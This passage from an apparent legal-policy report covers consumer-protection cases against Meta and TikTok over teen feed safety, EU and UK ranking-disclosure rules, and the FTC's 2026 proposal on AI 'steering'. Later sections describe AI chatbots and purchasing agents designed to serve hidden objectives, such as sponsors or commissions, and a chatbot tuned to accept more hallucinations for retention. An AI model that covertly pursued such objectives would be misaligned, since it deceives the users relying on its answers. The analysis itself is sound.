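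The documents have weaknesses as evidence. The meaning of "problematic use" depends on the researchers' definition, and a line in a research presentation is less direct evidence of how a feed works than its ranking code. In the Naver case, the Korean Supreme Court objected that a regulator can create a false picture by selecting a few records out of many. That objection applies at least as strongly to a company with tens of thousands of employees. Here, though, Narayanan's analysis of the algorithms supported the same conclusion as the presentation.

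Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told jurors that the company invested in safety because it was right and good for business. He said Meta designed its apps "to help people connect with friends and family", according to LAist. The state's lawyer, Linda Singer, in effect described another goal when she said "the output is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids", according to CBS News. Both descriptions could be true, since people spend time on an app that connects them with friends. The jury had to decide whether Meta's public account left out too much.

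### The verdict and how jurors counted violations

After a trial of nearly seven weeks and about a day of deliberation, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in unconscionable practices, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

The act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jurors settled on 37,500 people for each of the two claims, which made 75,000 violations and a penalty of $375 million.

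The state had asked for more than $2 billion. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the state wanted the maximum penalty on both claims for all 207,800 monthly teenage users in New Mexico. The jury counted 18% of them. According to Quartz, a juror later said this was the jury's estimate of how many teenagers might have been affected.

That instruction is close to a test of materiality, because jurors had to decide whether better information would have changed what people did, but their answer was a guess. The 37,500 figure also counts people rather than statements, so it doesn't show which of Meta's claims the jurors thought had misled people.

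In August, Judge Biedscheid ruled on the remaining claim. He found that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, namely a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He also accepted that the platforms had real benefits and that other companies shared the blame. He ordered Meta to change its products and to pay another $567 million, which brought the total to $942 million. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported that Meta would appeal.

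### Why Meta's published reports did not help it

Like Trivago, Meta argued that it had been open with the public. It publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate the "prevalence" of posts that break its rules, meaning the share of all views that go to such posts.

Users can have frequent bad experiences even when prevalence is low. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 views, or 0.05%, are of posts that break the rules on self-harm. A teenager who scrolls past 300 posts a day sees 2,100 a week, so on average she will see about one such post every week.

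Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, added that the reports measured how well Meta enforced its own rules using its own detection methods, so teenagers could not learn from them how common these experiences were. The judge agreed that the reports neither disclosed the risks nor corrected Meta's misrepresentations. The reports were also hard to find. In a demonstration at trial, a user had to open a menu, then the help pages, then the community guidelines to reach them, and nothing at sign-up pointed to them.

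### Three theories that are easy to confuse

Evidence that a feed maximizes engagement can support three different legal theories. The differences show up most clearly with an imaginary video app.

The app's owner says that its restricted setting blocks violent videos, but the setting doesn't. This is a false statement about safety. The regulator can prove that it is false by testing the setting, without knowing what the feed optimizes.

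In a case of **silence about the objective**, the feed's owner never mentions that it ranks videos by expected viewing time, while users believe it ranks them by quality. The regulator has to prove that users held that belief.

A feed can keep 13-year-olds awake until two in the morning even if its owner explains the ranking honestly on the first screen. This is **harmful design** without deception, so the regulator needs a law against unfair or harmful conduct, rather than one against misleading conduct.

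| Theory | What the state has to prove | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about safety | What the company claimed, and that the claim was false or misleading | The New Mexico jury, against Meta; a Texas judge, against TikTok |
| Silence about the objective | A belief about the feed that the silence left uncorrected | No jury or judge in these two states, as a ground on its own |
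| Harmful design | Harm to users, or unfair advantage taken of them | The New Mexico jury (unconscionable practices) and judge (public nuisance) |

The New Mexico case came close to the middle theory, because the judge's instruction counted people who had not been told of the risks. But a company can disclose a risk without disclosing its objective, or the reverse. For example, it could warn teenagers that heavy use might harm their sleep without revealing how it ranks videos.

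The theory that silence about the objective misleads users may also be the weakest on the facts. Many adults would guess that a free app funded by advertising is designed to take up as much of their attention as possible. As in *Leonard Porter*, the case about unmarked craft goods in Alaska, a regulator would need evidence that users believed otherwise. Such evidence might exist for younger teenagers, or for an app that described its feed as showing "what matters most to you".

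A court can find that a company's safety claim was false without deciding whether its product caused harm, but a finding of harmful design requires proof that it did. The state called Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. His estimate rests partly on a survey, and he could adjust only for the other influences that the survey recorded. It also covers all social media, so it doesn't isolate Meta's contribution.

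### The multistate case against Meta

In 2023, 29 states sued Meta together in federal court in California. The first trial began in Oakland in August 2026, with consumer protection claims from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The states also accused Meta of illegally collecting data on children under 13.

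The trial lasted about a week. On 26 August, the day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, began to testify, the attorneys general announced a settlement covering 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" about its design features. That remains an allegation, because neither the jury nor the judge had ruled on it.

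Keller (2026) pointed out in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Meta committed to at least $12 billion of the $17 billion headline figure, and will pay the other $5 billion only if the states persuade its competitors to accept similar terms. She could find no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals.

New Mexico won a second verdict against Meta in September 2026, in a different lawsuit under the same act, over what the company had told Facebook users about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. One statement at issue was Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 promise that "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone", according to Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*. The jury found 43.9 million wilful violations. The penalty was $25 billion (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion,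 its biggest fine ever*, 2026), or about $570 per violation. The verdict has little to do with feeds, but it confirms that specific false statements are the easiest thing to sue over.

### The cases against TikTok

Texas has gone furthest. On 10 September 2026, Judge Cory Liu ruled that TikTok had misled consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content, according to MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026). He granted partial summary judgment, which a judge does when the facts on a point are clear enough to need no trial. The ruling concerned TikTok's claims about its content moderation and how well its "restricted mode" worked, according to Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content*.

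Alabama's lawsuit, which also accused TikTok of misleading consumers about safety, was due to be the first case against the company to go to trial. TikTok settled in late September, just before trial, for at least $100 million. Alabama's payout could reach $300 million if 40 other attorneys general reach similar agreements (Jones, 2026, *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*). The settlement will also let teenagers in Alabama choose a feed that isn't personalized, a term that bears directly on the feed's objective (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*).

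At least 27 other states and Washington, DC, had sued TikTok by then, according to *First US trial against TikTok* (2026). Their deception claims are similar. In a February order, for example, the Scott Circuit Court (2026) summarized Kentucky's complaint as alleging that TikTok's statements about safety features and content controls were incomplete or misleading.

### Is "safety comes first" puffery?

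In its petition, the Texas Attorney General's Office also alleged that TikTok falsely stated that "[m]ental well-being comes first on TikTok". A company can answer that the slogan is puffery, because every business says it cares about its customers and no test could establish whether wellbeing "comes first".

This defence is strong for a slogan that stands alone, but it weakens as the company adds detail. A claim that a setting filters out mature videos describes what a product does, and anyone can check it by switching the setting on and watching. Both grounds on which Texas won are of this type.

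A statement about priorities falls between the two. It implies that the company usually chooses wellbeing over growth when they conflict. If the company's records showed that managers had repeatedly rejected safety changes because the changes would reduce the time users spend on the platform, a court could find the statement false. A single rejected proposal would prove much less, because a company that spends heavily on safety can still turn down an expensive or ineffective idea.

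Calling the statement an opinion doesn't necessarily make it lawful either. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut the basis a reasonable listener would assume the opinion had. Consumer protection law has its own tests, but the reasoning applies fairly naturally to an executive who calls a platform safe after reading research suggesting it isn't.

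### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a user defames somebody on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. Meta and TikTok argue that the states' claims are really about users' posts and decisions on how to display them. Meta also invoked the First Amendment.

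A Section 230 defence is easiest to answer when the claim is about a company's false statement regarding its own product, because Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided. New Mexico drafted its complaint with this in mind and targeted Meta's conduct in designing and describing its products. The court rejected the Section 230 defence in May 2024 and again in August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*.

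Harmful design is harder to separate from publishing, because choosing which posts to show is a large part of what a publisher does. In the multistate case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in October 2024 that Section 230 barred some of the states' claims about design features, but she let most of the case go ahead, including claims about misleading statements. In California's own case against TikTok, a state judge tentatively rejected the Section 230 defence in February 2026 even for claims about addictive algorithms, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

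Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a site's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that it protected one site's recommendations because they were tools for spreading users' content. In 2024, the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression and therefore not protected.

Platforms can also fairly object that almost every company has said something reassuring about safety, so a state could use deception law to recast any complaint about users' posts as a complaint about the reassurance. Courts can guard against this by requiring the state to identify a particular statement and show that it was false. Falsity is easier to show for a statement about a restricted setting than for a general promise to care.

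### Does research prove deceit?

Companies also argue that internal research shows concern, because a business that didn't care about teenagers would not pay people to study their sleep. If courts use the results against it, other businesses may stop doing such research. After the August ruling, Meta said it had "been transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors".

The worry about incentives is serious, especially for regulators who will depend on developers to study their own AI systems. But it is a weak legal defence, because the states mostly did not have to prove bad motives. A company can care about a problem, study it honestly and still mislead the public about it. Liability depends on the gap between what the research showed and what the company was saying at the time. New Mexico had to show knowledge, and also wilfulness to obtain a penalty, but neither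 requires a motive to harm anyone.

The defence works better when a state uses the documents loosely. An employee's worry is not a finding, and a disturbing percentage from one survey doesn't make every reassuring statement false. A state has to match the documents to the company's statements by date and subject. The 18.3% figure from August 2022 is strong evidence about a statement on teenagers' wellbeing made that autumn, but almost none about one made in 2019.

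### What documents and witnesses added to the outputs

Someone who could see only the outputs of Instagram's feed would have known that it sometimes recommended children to dangerous adults, but not whether Meta was aware of this. The June 2019 test showed that staff at the company knew by then, so the state could compare what they knew with everything Meta said afterwards.

The documents also showed the objective, which researchers studying TikTok's political recommendations could not determine from outside. New Mexico had the staff's own description of teen ranking and an expert to connect it to how the algorithm worked.

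Live witnesses can explain what a phrase like "engagement terms" means and whether a presentation described the product or one researcher's theory, and the other side can cross-examine them. But former employees' evidence has limits. Bejar had left by the end of 2021, so he could not say from experience how Instagram ranked posts for teenagers when Meta's staff wrote about it in 2023. Former employees may also have quarrelled with the company or seen only their own team's part of it.

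Testimony can put pressure on a company before a verdict. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* credits the multistate settlement partly to the states' lawyers quickly changing strategy during the trial. Trivago avoided that risk by calling none of its officers or employees as witnesses.

All of this depended on Meta having done its own research. The 26% figure exists because someone at the company ran a test in 2019 and recorded the result.

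## Laws that require ranking criteria to be disclosed

New Mexico had to establish what Meta had told the public before it could show that any of it was misleading. A disclosure law shortens that task by requiring a business to explain its ranking criteria. A business that says nothing breaks the law, regardless of what users believed.

A regulator bringing an ordinary misleading-conduct case against the broadband site would have to show that visitors took the order of the plans to be impartial. Under a ban on undisclosed payments for rank, it would need only a contract in which a provider pays for a higher place and a screenshot of the results with no notice of the payment. Nobody would have to decide what "the best broadband deal for you" conveyed, or how much weight the ranking gave the $80 commission relative to price.

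A disclosure law saves the regulator less work when the business publishes a false statement. If the business writes "We rank plans by price and speed" on its site, the regulator has an express claim to challenge, but it still has to find out what determines the ranking.

### The ban on hidden payments

The EU's strictest rule is point 11a of Annex I to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to *Article 3 Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC*, it bans showing search results "without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". The EU added it in 2019, and it has applied since May 2022. Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the average consumer would have decided differently. In cross-border cases where the trader's turnover is unknown, national law must allow fines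 of at least €2 million.

Payment includes indirect forms, such as a hotel agreeing to a higher commission in return for a better position. The rule doesn't cover ordinary listing fees that have no effect on the ranking.

The word "specifically" in point 11a leaves some gaps. Coupang's promotion of its own goods would probably fall outside the provision, because no seller paid for it. So would the broadband site's click-trained model, if it favoured high-paying providers only because they had appeared at the top of the page in earlier years. It is less clear whether point 11a covers a site that gives weight to commissions without telling the providers, because they pay the commission without knowing that it affects their ranking.

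### Three duties to publish the main criteria

Other EU rules require businesses to disclose the "main parameters" of their rankings, meaning the criteria that most affect the order, whether or not anyone paid for a higher position.

| Rule | Who must disclose | Whom it mainly protects | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 7(4a) | Sites that let consumers search the offers of different sellers | Consumers | A section that users can easily reach from the results page |
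| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Marketplaces, booking sites and search engines | Businesses that sell through them or appear in their results | Terms and conditions, or a public description for search engines |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that recommend content or products, except the smallest | Users, mostly consumers | Terms and conditions |

Under Article 7(4a), the main ranking parameters and their relative importance are material information. A regulator therefore doesn't have to argue that consumers need this information, but must still show that omitting it was likely to affect a consumer's decision.

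The Platform-to-Business Regulation has applied since July 2020. It requires a marketplace to give reasons for the relative importance of its main ranking parameters, and to explain how sellers can pay to influence their rank. The marketplace may keep its algorithm secret, along with details that would help sellers manipulate the results. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the ranking rules exist purely to protect business users. A hotel that drops ten places in the results can use the rules to complain even if no guest noticed the change.

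Regulators made little use of this law for most of its first six years, according to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*. Then in November 2025, Italy's communications regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms and conditions, and in January 2026 Booking.com changed its own to meet a French deadline. But the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law. Göhsl's *The EU may repeal P2B regulation as part of its digital omnibus* (2026) points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the regulation, so lawmakers would have to amend that act too. A joint objection on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site, argues that national authorities play a crucial role in handling businesses'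 complaints about ranking.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers social media feeds as well as shopping. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the main parameters must "explain why certain information is suggested" and include the most significant criteria. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that the platform doesn't have to list every parameter. But if expected viewing time carries the most weight in a video feed, the platform has to disclose it. An American state that sues over the same omission has to prove what users believed about the feed.

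### Britain's hotel-booking undertakings

In February 2019, the hotel-booking sites Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and Trivago formally promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that they would tell users when the commission a hotel paid had affected its place in the results. They also agreed to stop giving false impressions of a room's popularity and to include compulsory charges in the headline price. They had until 1 September to comply.

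The CMA did not find that anyone had broken the law, and not every site had used every practice. It could not have imposed a penalty itself, because only a court could decide whether a practice was illegal. It turned the promises into principles for the whole sector, which it set out in *Being transparent with your customers* (2019), and another 25 booking platforms and hotel chains later signed up. The CMA won commitments from some of the largest booking sites without going to court, but it published no findings on how much commissions had distorted the rankings.

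Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the CMA to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, subject to appeal. For a booking company with £2 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be £200 million.

The Act did not copy point 11a, which the EU adopted as Britain was leaving. A UK case about hidden commissions still depends on the general rules against misleading actions and omissions, so the CMA must show a likely effect on consumers' decisions. The Act mainly changes what a business risks by refusing to settle.

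### Google's hotel stars in France

French hotels can apply for an official rating of one to five stars from Atout France, the national tourism agency. Google showed its own ratings on the same scale in its search and map results, and hoteliers complained that users would mistake them for the official ones.

The DGCCRF, France's consumer protection authority, automatically collected Google's ratings for more than 7,500 hotels and compared them with Atout France's. It concluded that Google's presentation of the ratings was a misleading commercial practice. Google Ireland and Google France agreed to pay €1.1 million to settle, with the public prosecutor's approval, according to the DGCCRF's *Classement trompeur des hébergements touristiques par Google* (2021). Google had corrected the ratings in September 2019, after the investigation began, and now uses the official stars. PhocusWire reported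 that, according to the agency, the practice also hurt hotels shown with fewer stars than they had earned.

The DGCCRF relied on the ban on misleading practices rather than a duty to publish ranking criteria. It could check Google's stars against the correct rating for each hotel in the official register, whereas most ranking cases have no correct answer to check against. It could therefore prove the mismatch without learning how Google calculated its stars or whether they served a commercial aim.

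### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty new duties for digital businesses, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force.

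One clause would extend disclosure from rankings to AI agents that buy things for consumers. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval before buying, even if the consumer had told it to act alone. The law firm William Fry, in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), observes that an agent funded by commissions would have to ask before each purchase, while one funded by subscriptions would not.

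A breach would be unfair in itself, so a regulator could prove its case by showing the payment and the missing notice. But a preference that an agent learned in training would not trigger the clause unless there was a payment or conflict of interest. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

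### Powers to demand data and code

A published list of criteria is only as reliable as the regulator's ability to check it.

| Power | When the regulator can use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Section 155 notice (ACCC, Australia) | It has reason to believe the recipient knows something about a possible breach | Information, documents and testimony under oath |
| Civil investigative demand (FTC, US) | It is investigating a possible breach | Documents, written answers and testimony |
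| Section 6(b) order (FTC, US) | It wants to study a company or industry, with no suspected breach | Written reports and answers to specific questions |
| Digital Services Act (European Commission) | It is monitoring or investigating a very large platform | Data, documents, explanations of algorithms, and access to the algorithms themselves |

The first two powers suit a regulator that already suspects a particular company. In Australia, ignoring a section 155 notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce its demands, which gives a reluctant company time to dispute their scope.

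Section 6(b) is more useful when the FTC doesn't yet know what to look for. In September 2025, the FTC used it to order seven companies with AI companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they made money from users' engagement and how they tested for harm to children. A company's answers commit it to an account that the FTC can later compare with internal records, but they can't show that its model works as described.

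European law gives the broadest powers to obtain information about ranking systems, though the strongest apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can require such a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. In January 2025, it told X to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes. Approved outside researchers can also request data to study risks to society.

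These platforms must also assess the risks of their recommender systems every year and pay for an independent audit. This partly solves a problem in the New Mexico case, where the best evidence existed only because Meta had chosen to do the research. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the impact of the act's transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them. The broadband site would be far too small for these provisions to apply, so a regulator would have to rely on ordinary national powers.

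### Can a list of criteria describe a trained model?

A list of main parameters can be accurate and complete for a formula with five inputs and fixed weights. A trained ranking model may have hundreds of inputs, and the importance of each can depend on the others. The law applies to both. The European Commission's 2020 guidelines on Article 5 describe ranking in general as "a form of data-driven, algorithmic decision-making".

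Developers can estimate an input's importance by shuffling its values among the plans and counting how often the top result changes. Suppose the broadband site does this with its click-trained model:

| Input shuffled | Searches in which the top plan changes |
|---|---|
| Price | 45% |
| Provider's name | 10% |
| Provider's past click rate | 10% |
| Provider's name and past click rate together | 50% |

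Price looks by far the most important input when the inputs are tested one at a time. But the name and the click rate carry much the same information, so the model can still use one when the other is scrambled. Together they matter more than price. The site could therefore honestly publish "mainly price" and be wrong. An expert who grouped the inputs differently would reach a different answer, much as the two experts did in Trivago.

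A correct list of inputs can still leave out what customers most need to know. "Price, speed and popularity with our users" would accurately describe this model's inputs, but it would not tell the customer that some providers became popular because they had paid for the top positions. Disclosing the objective ("we put first the plan you are most likely to accept") and the site's commissions would help more. Article 27 requires a platform to explain why it suggests something, which arguably includes disclosing the objective and not only the inputs. But a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know its model has learned, however the law words the duty.

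### Do people read the disclosures?

Two of the three EU duties place most of the information in terms and conditions, which hardly anyone reads. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. The study covered software licences, but there is no obvious reason why a page on ranking parameters would attract more readers.

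A notice beside the results is more likely to work. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Clear and intuitive disclosures benefit consumers on online marketplaces* (2022) studied notices about paid rankings and found that their effectiveness depended heavily on how they were presented. That supports point 11a's requirement of clear disclosure and is consistent with the Australian court's view that few people would find text behind Trivago's information button.

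People who notice a conflict of interest may not know how far to correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure doesn't change a ranking formula by itself, but the formula's designers might feel freer to increase the weight on commissions once the site has a notice.

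Disclosures can still be useful to people other than customers. A journalist, a rival or a hotel that has lost its place in the ranking may read the page and test its claims. A regulator can also use the published criteria as an express statement in an ordinary misleading-conduct case. But publication can help the company too. Naver's description of its ranking helped persuade the Korean Supreme Court that shoppers would not have expected a simple comparison of merit.

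## The FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed AI objectives

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to publish ranking criteria, as EU law does. In July 2026, the FTC proposed using section 5, the general ban on deception that it already enforces, to get a similar result for AI systems. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company probably deceives its users if it designs a system to serve an objective they wouldn't expect and doesn't tell them. The FTC calls this "steering".

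Nearly all the examples that have drawn comment concern political ideology, but the legal argument applies equally well to a chatbot that pushes a sponsor's vacuum cleaners.

### Where the proposal came from

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI rules with a light national policy. Congress had been unwilling to do this itself. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a bill's ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

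The FTC released the proposal almost four months late. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, recalls that some observers thought the agency had quietly dropped the idea. The commissioners, none of whom were from the opposing party, approved the proposal 2 to 0 on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month.

A policy statement tells the public how an agency interprets the law, but it is not binding. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found it curious that the FTC had asked for comments on one at all (*Ctrl + Alt + Deceive*, 2026). The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal on 31 August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Judges could still reject the reasoning in a final version, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The FTC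 could also use the proposal's legal theory in court without finalizing the statement, including in its current investigations of AI developers.

### The argument step by step

1. AI companies sell their systems as tools for solving users' problems. The FTC cites slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Like an expert in your pocket". It concludes that the companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
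2. Users therefore expect a system to pursue their own objectives, which usually include an accurate answer. The FTC adds that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time, a figure that PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* traces to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward something else is likely to mislead those users. Its motive is irrelevant. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) lists profit, a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law among the motives the FTC has in mind.
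4. Honest errors don't count. The FTC treats hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces as if they were facts, as a limit of the technology. It asks whether the company designed the system to "intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective".
5. A clear and prominent disclosure can change what users expect, and so prevent the deception.

The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users will often expect this. It also admits in a footnote that the exact line between bias and ordinary design may be hard to draw.

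The FTC would presume, for a whole industry, both what companies have represented and that it matters to customers. If courts accepted these presumptions, an investigator would need to prove only what a system did and why. This would greatly reduce what investigators have to prove, and most of the objections are to some part of that reduction.

### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of pressure on companies to steer AI outputs is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency reads the act as requiring companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts. A practice that looks neutral has a disparate impact when it puts one group at a disadvantage, as when a tenant-screening formula rejects far more Black applicants than equally reliable white ones. In its press release, the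 FTC accused Colorado of making companies change their outputs to advance the state's "ideological objectives".

By then Colorado had replaced the law that the executive order attacked. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the rules at the centre of the dispute as already repealed. The FTC's statement cites the act as amended by Senate Bill 26-189, which Colorado enacted on 14 May 2026, so the agency also objects to the replacement. The agency points to a provision that can make AI companies liable when customers use their products to discriminate. Moriarty writes that the new version measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws. The new version had not taken effect when the comment period closed.

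The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5 and must give way. But no critic has found a state law that requires deception, and a company can obey both state and federal law by disclosing what it does. A firm that sells credit-scoring software could adjust its scores as Colorado requires and tell lenders so on the first screen. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, and Moriarty both make this point.

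The remaining, broader argument is that Colorado's law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Moriarty notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the doctrine behind this argument "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal, and the rest does not depend on it.

### Is there evidence of what users expect?

Sayyed accepts that hidden objectives can deceive people, but he argues that the FTC has assumed what it has to prove. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" look like puffery, and the agency's 1983 statement would require outside evidence that users read a specific promise into them. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but people could also rely on a system they expect to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

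The companies' promises also differ. In their joint *Comments* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation contrast xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who has read both has some reason to expect different behaviour. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

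The FTC's 1984 decision in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, causes further difficulty. The agency's staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to treat such a "pure omission" as deceptive, because deception would then have almost no limits. Moriarty thinks the new theory of what every AI product implies looks much like the one they rejected.

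A further objection is less convincing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) cites surveys in which Americans say they distrust AI. But someone may distrust a chatbot because it makes mistakes and still not know that a sponsor has paid for its answers. Only beliefs about a system's objective, not general trust in AI, bear directly on this theory.

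A survey could measure those beliefs. Suppose a company's home page promises "honest advice on what to buy". Researchers show the page to 300 people and a version without the promise to another 300, then ask both groups whether payments from brands affect the chatbot's recommendations. If 55% of the first group say no and 30% of the second do, the promise probably accounts for the 25-point difference. The 30% is more relevant to the FTC's theory about the whole industry, because it is the share of people who expect independence without being promised it.

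The objection is therefore strong against a presumption that covers every AI company, but much weaker against a case about one company's specific promise. The FTC could have commissioned such surveys before it published the statement. Sayyed suggests the FTC could still gather evidence with section 6(b) orders.

### Does a language model have a neutral state?

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) and the three advocacy groups argue that no model is neutral by default, contrary to what the word "steer" suggests.

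Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The model then imitates the patterns in that text, including its errors and disagreements, and is a poor assistant. Developers train it further to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and stop when it has finished. In one common method, people pick which of several answers they prefer, and developers train the model to produce more answers of that kind. At each stage, developers make choices about what a good answer is. They also have to work to make the model accurate, so removing their influence would not produce an accurate model.

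The law firm ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King. ChatGPT also chose Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. The FTC's test seems to require deciding which list is "worse", which nobody could do.

This is a good argument against measuring steering from a natural starting point, but companies can still deceive people about steering. Hotel offers have no natural order either, and Trivago misled its users about the order it had chosen. A regulator can compare what a company said about its system with what the company told the system to do. It can also run the same model with and without an instruction to measure that instruction's effect, even though neither version is neutral.

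Sayyed would limit the theory to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. The FTC could then act against a company that falsely denied giving its chatbot political instructions, but it could not decide whether Einstein mattered more than Ford. The limit would make the theory much easier to apply, and the FTC could still pursue cases where a sponsor influenced a chatbot despite a promise of independence.

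The critics' account of training also weakens the FTC's exception for honest error. Developers decide how confident a model must be before it answers. Suppose a cautious chatbot answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 35 wrong. The company then lowers that threshold because users come back more often to a chatbot that always has an answer. The chatbot now answers 950 questions and gets 140 wrong. Each error is a hallucination, but the company knowingly accepted four times as many to keep its users. The exception would be easier to defend if it covered only errors that the company was trying to reduce.

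A learned objective is also hard to classify. The company didn't design it, but it isn't simply a limit on what the technology can do.

### Does correcting bias make a system less accurate?

The FTC warns that a company might "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* takes this to mean that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate, and calls that claim false. The Lawyers' Committee argues that bias itself causes inaccurate outputs.

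Facial recognition is ZwillGen's main example. Developers trained early systems mostly on white men's faces, and those systems made more mistakes with everyone else. The effect of correcting this is easy to see with invented figures for 1,000 photographs:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 800 photographs of white men | 792 correct (99%) | 784 correct (98%) |
| 200 photographs of other people | 160 correct (80%) | 190 correct (95%) |
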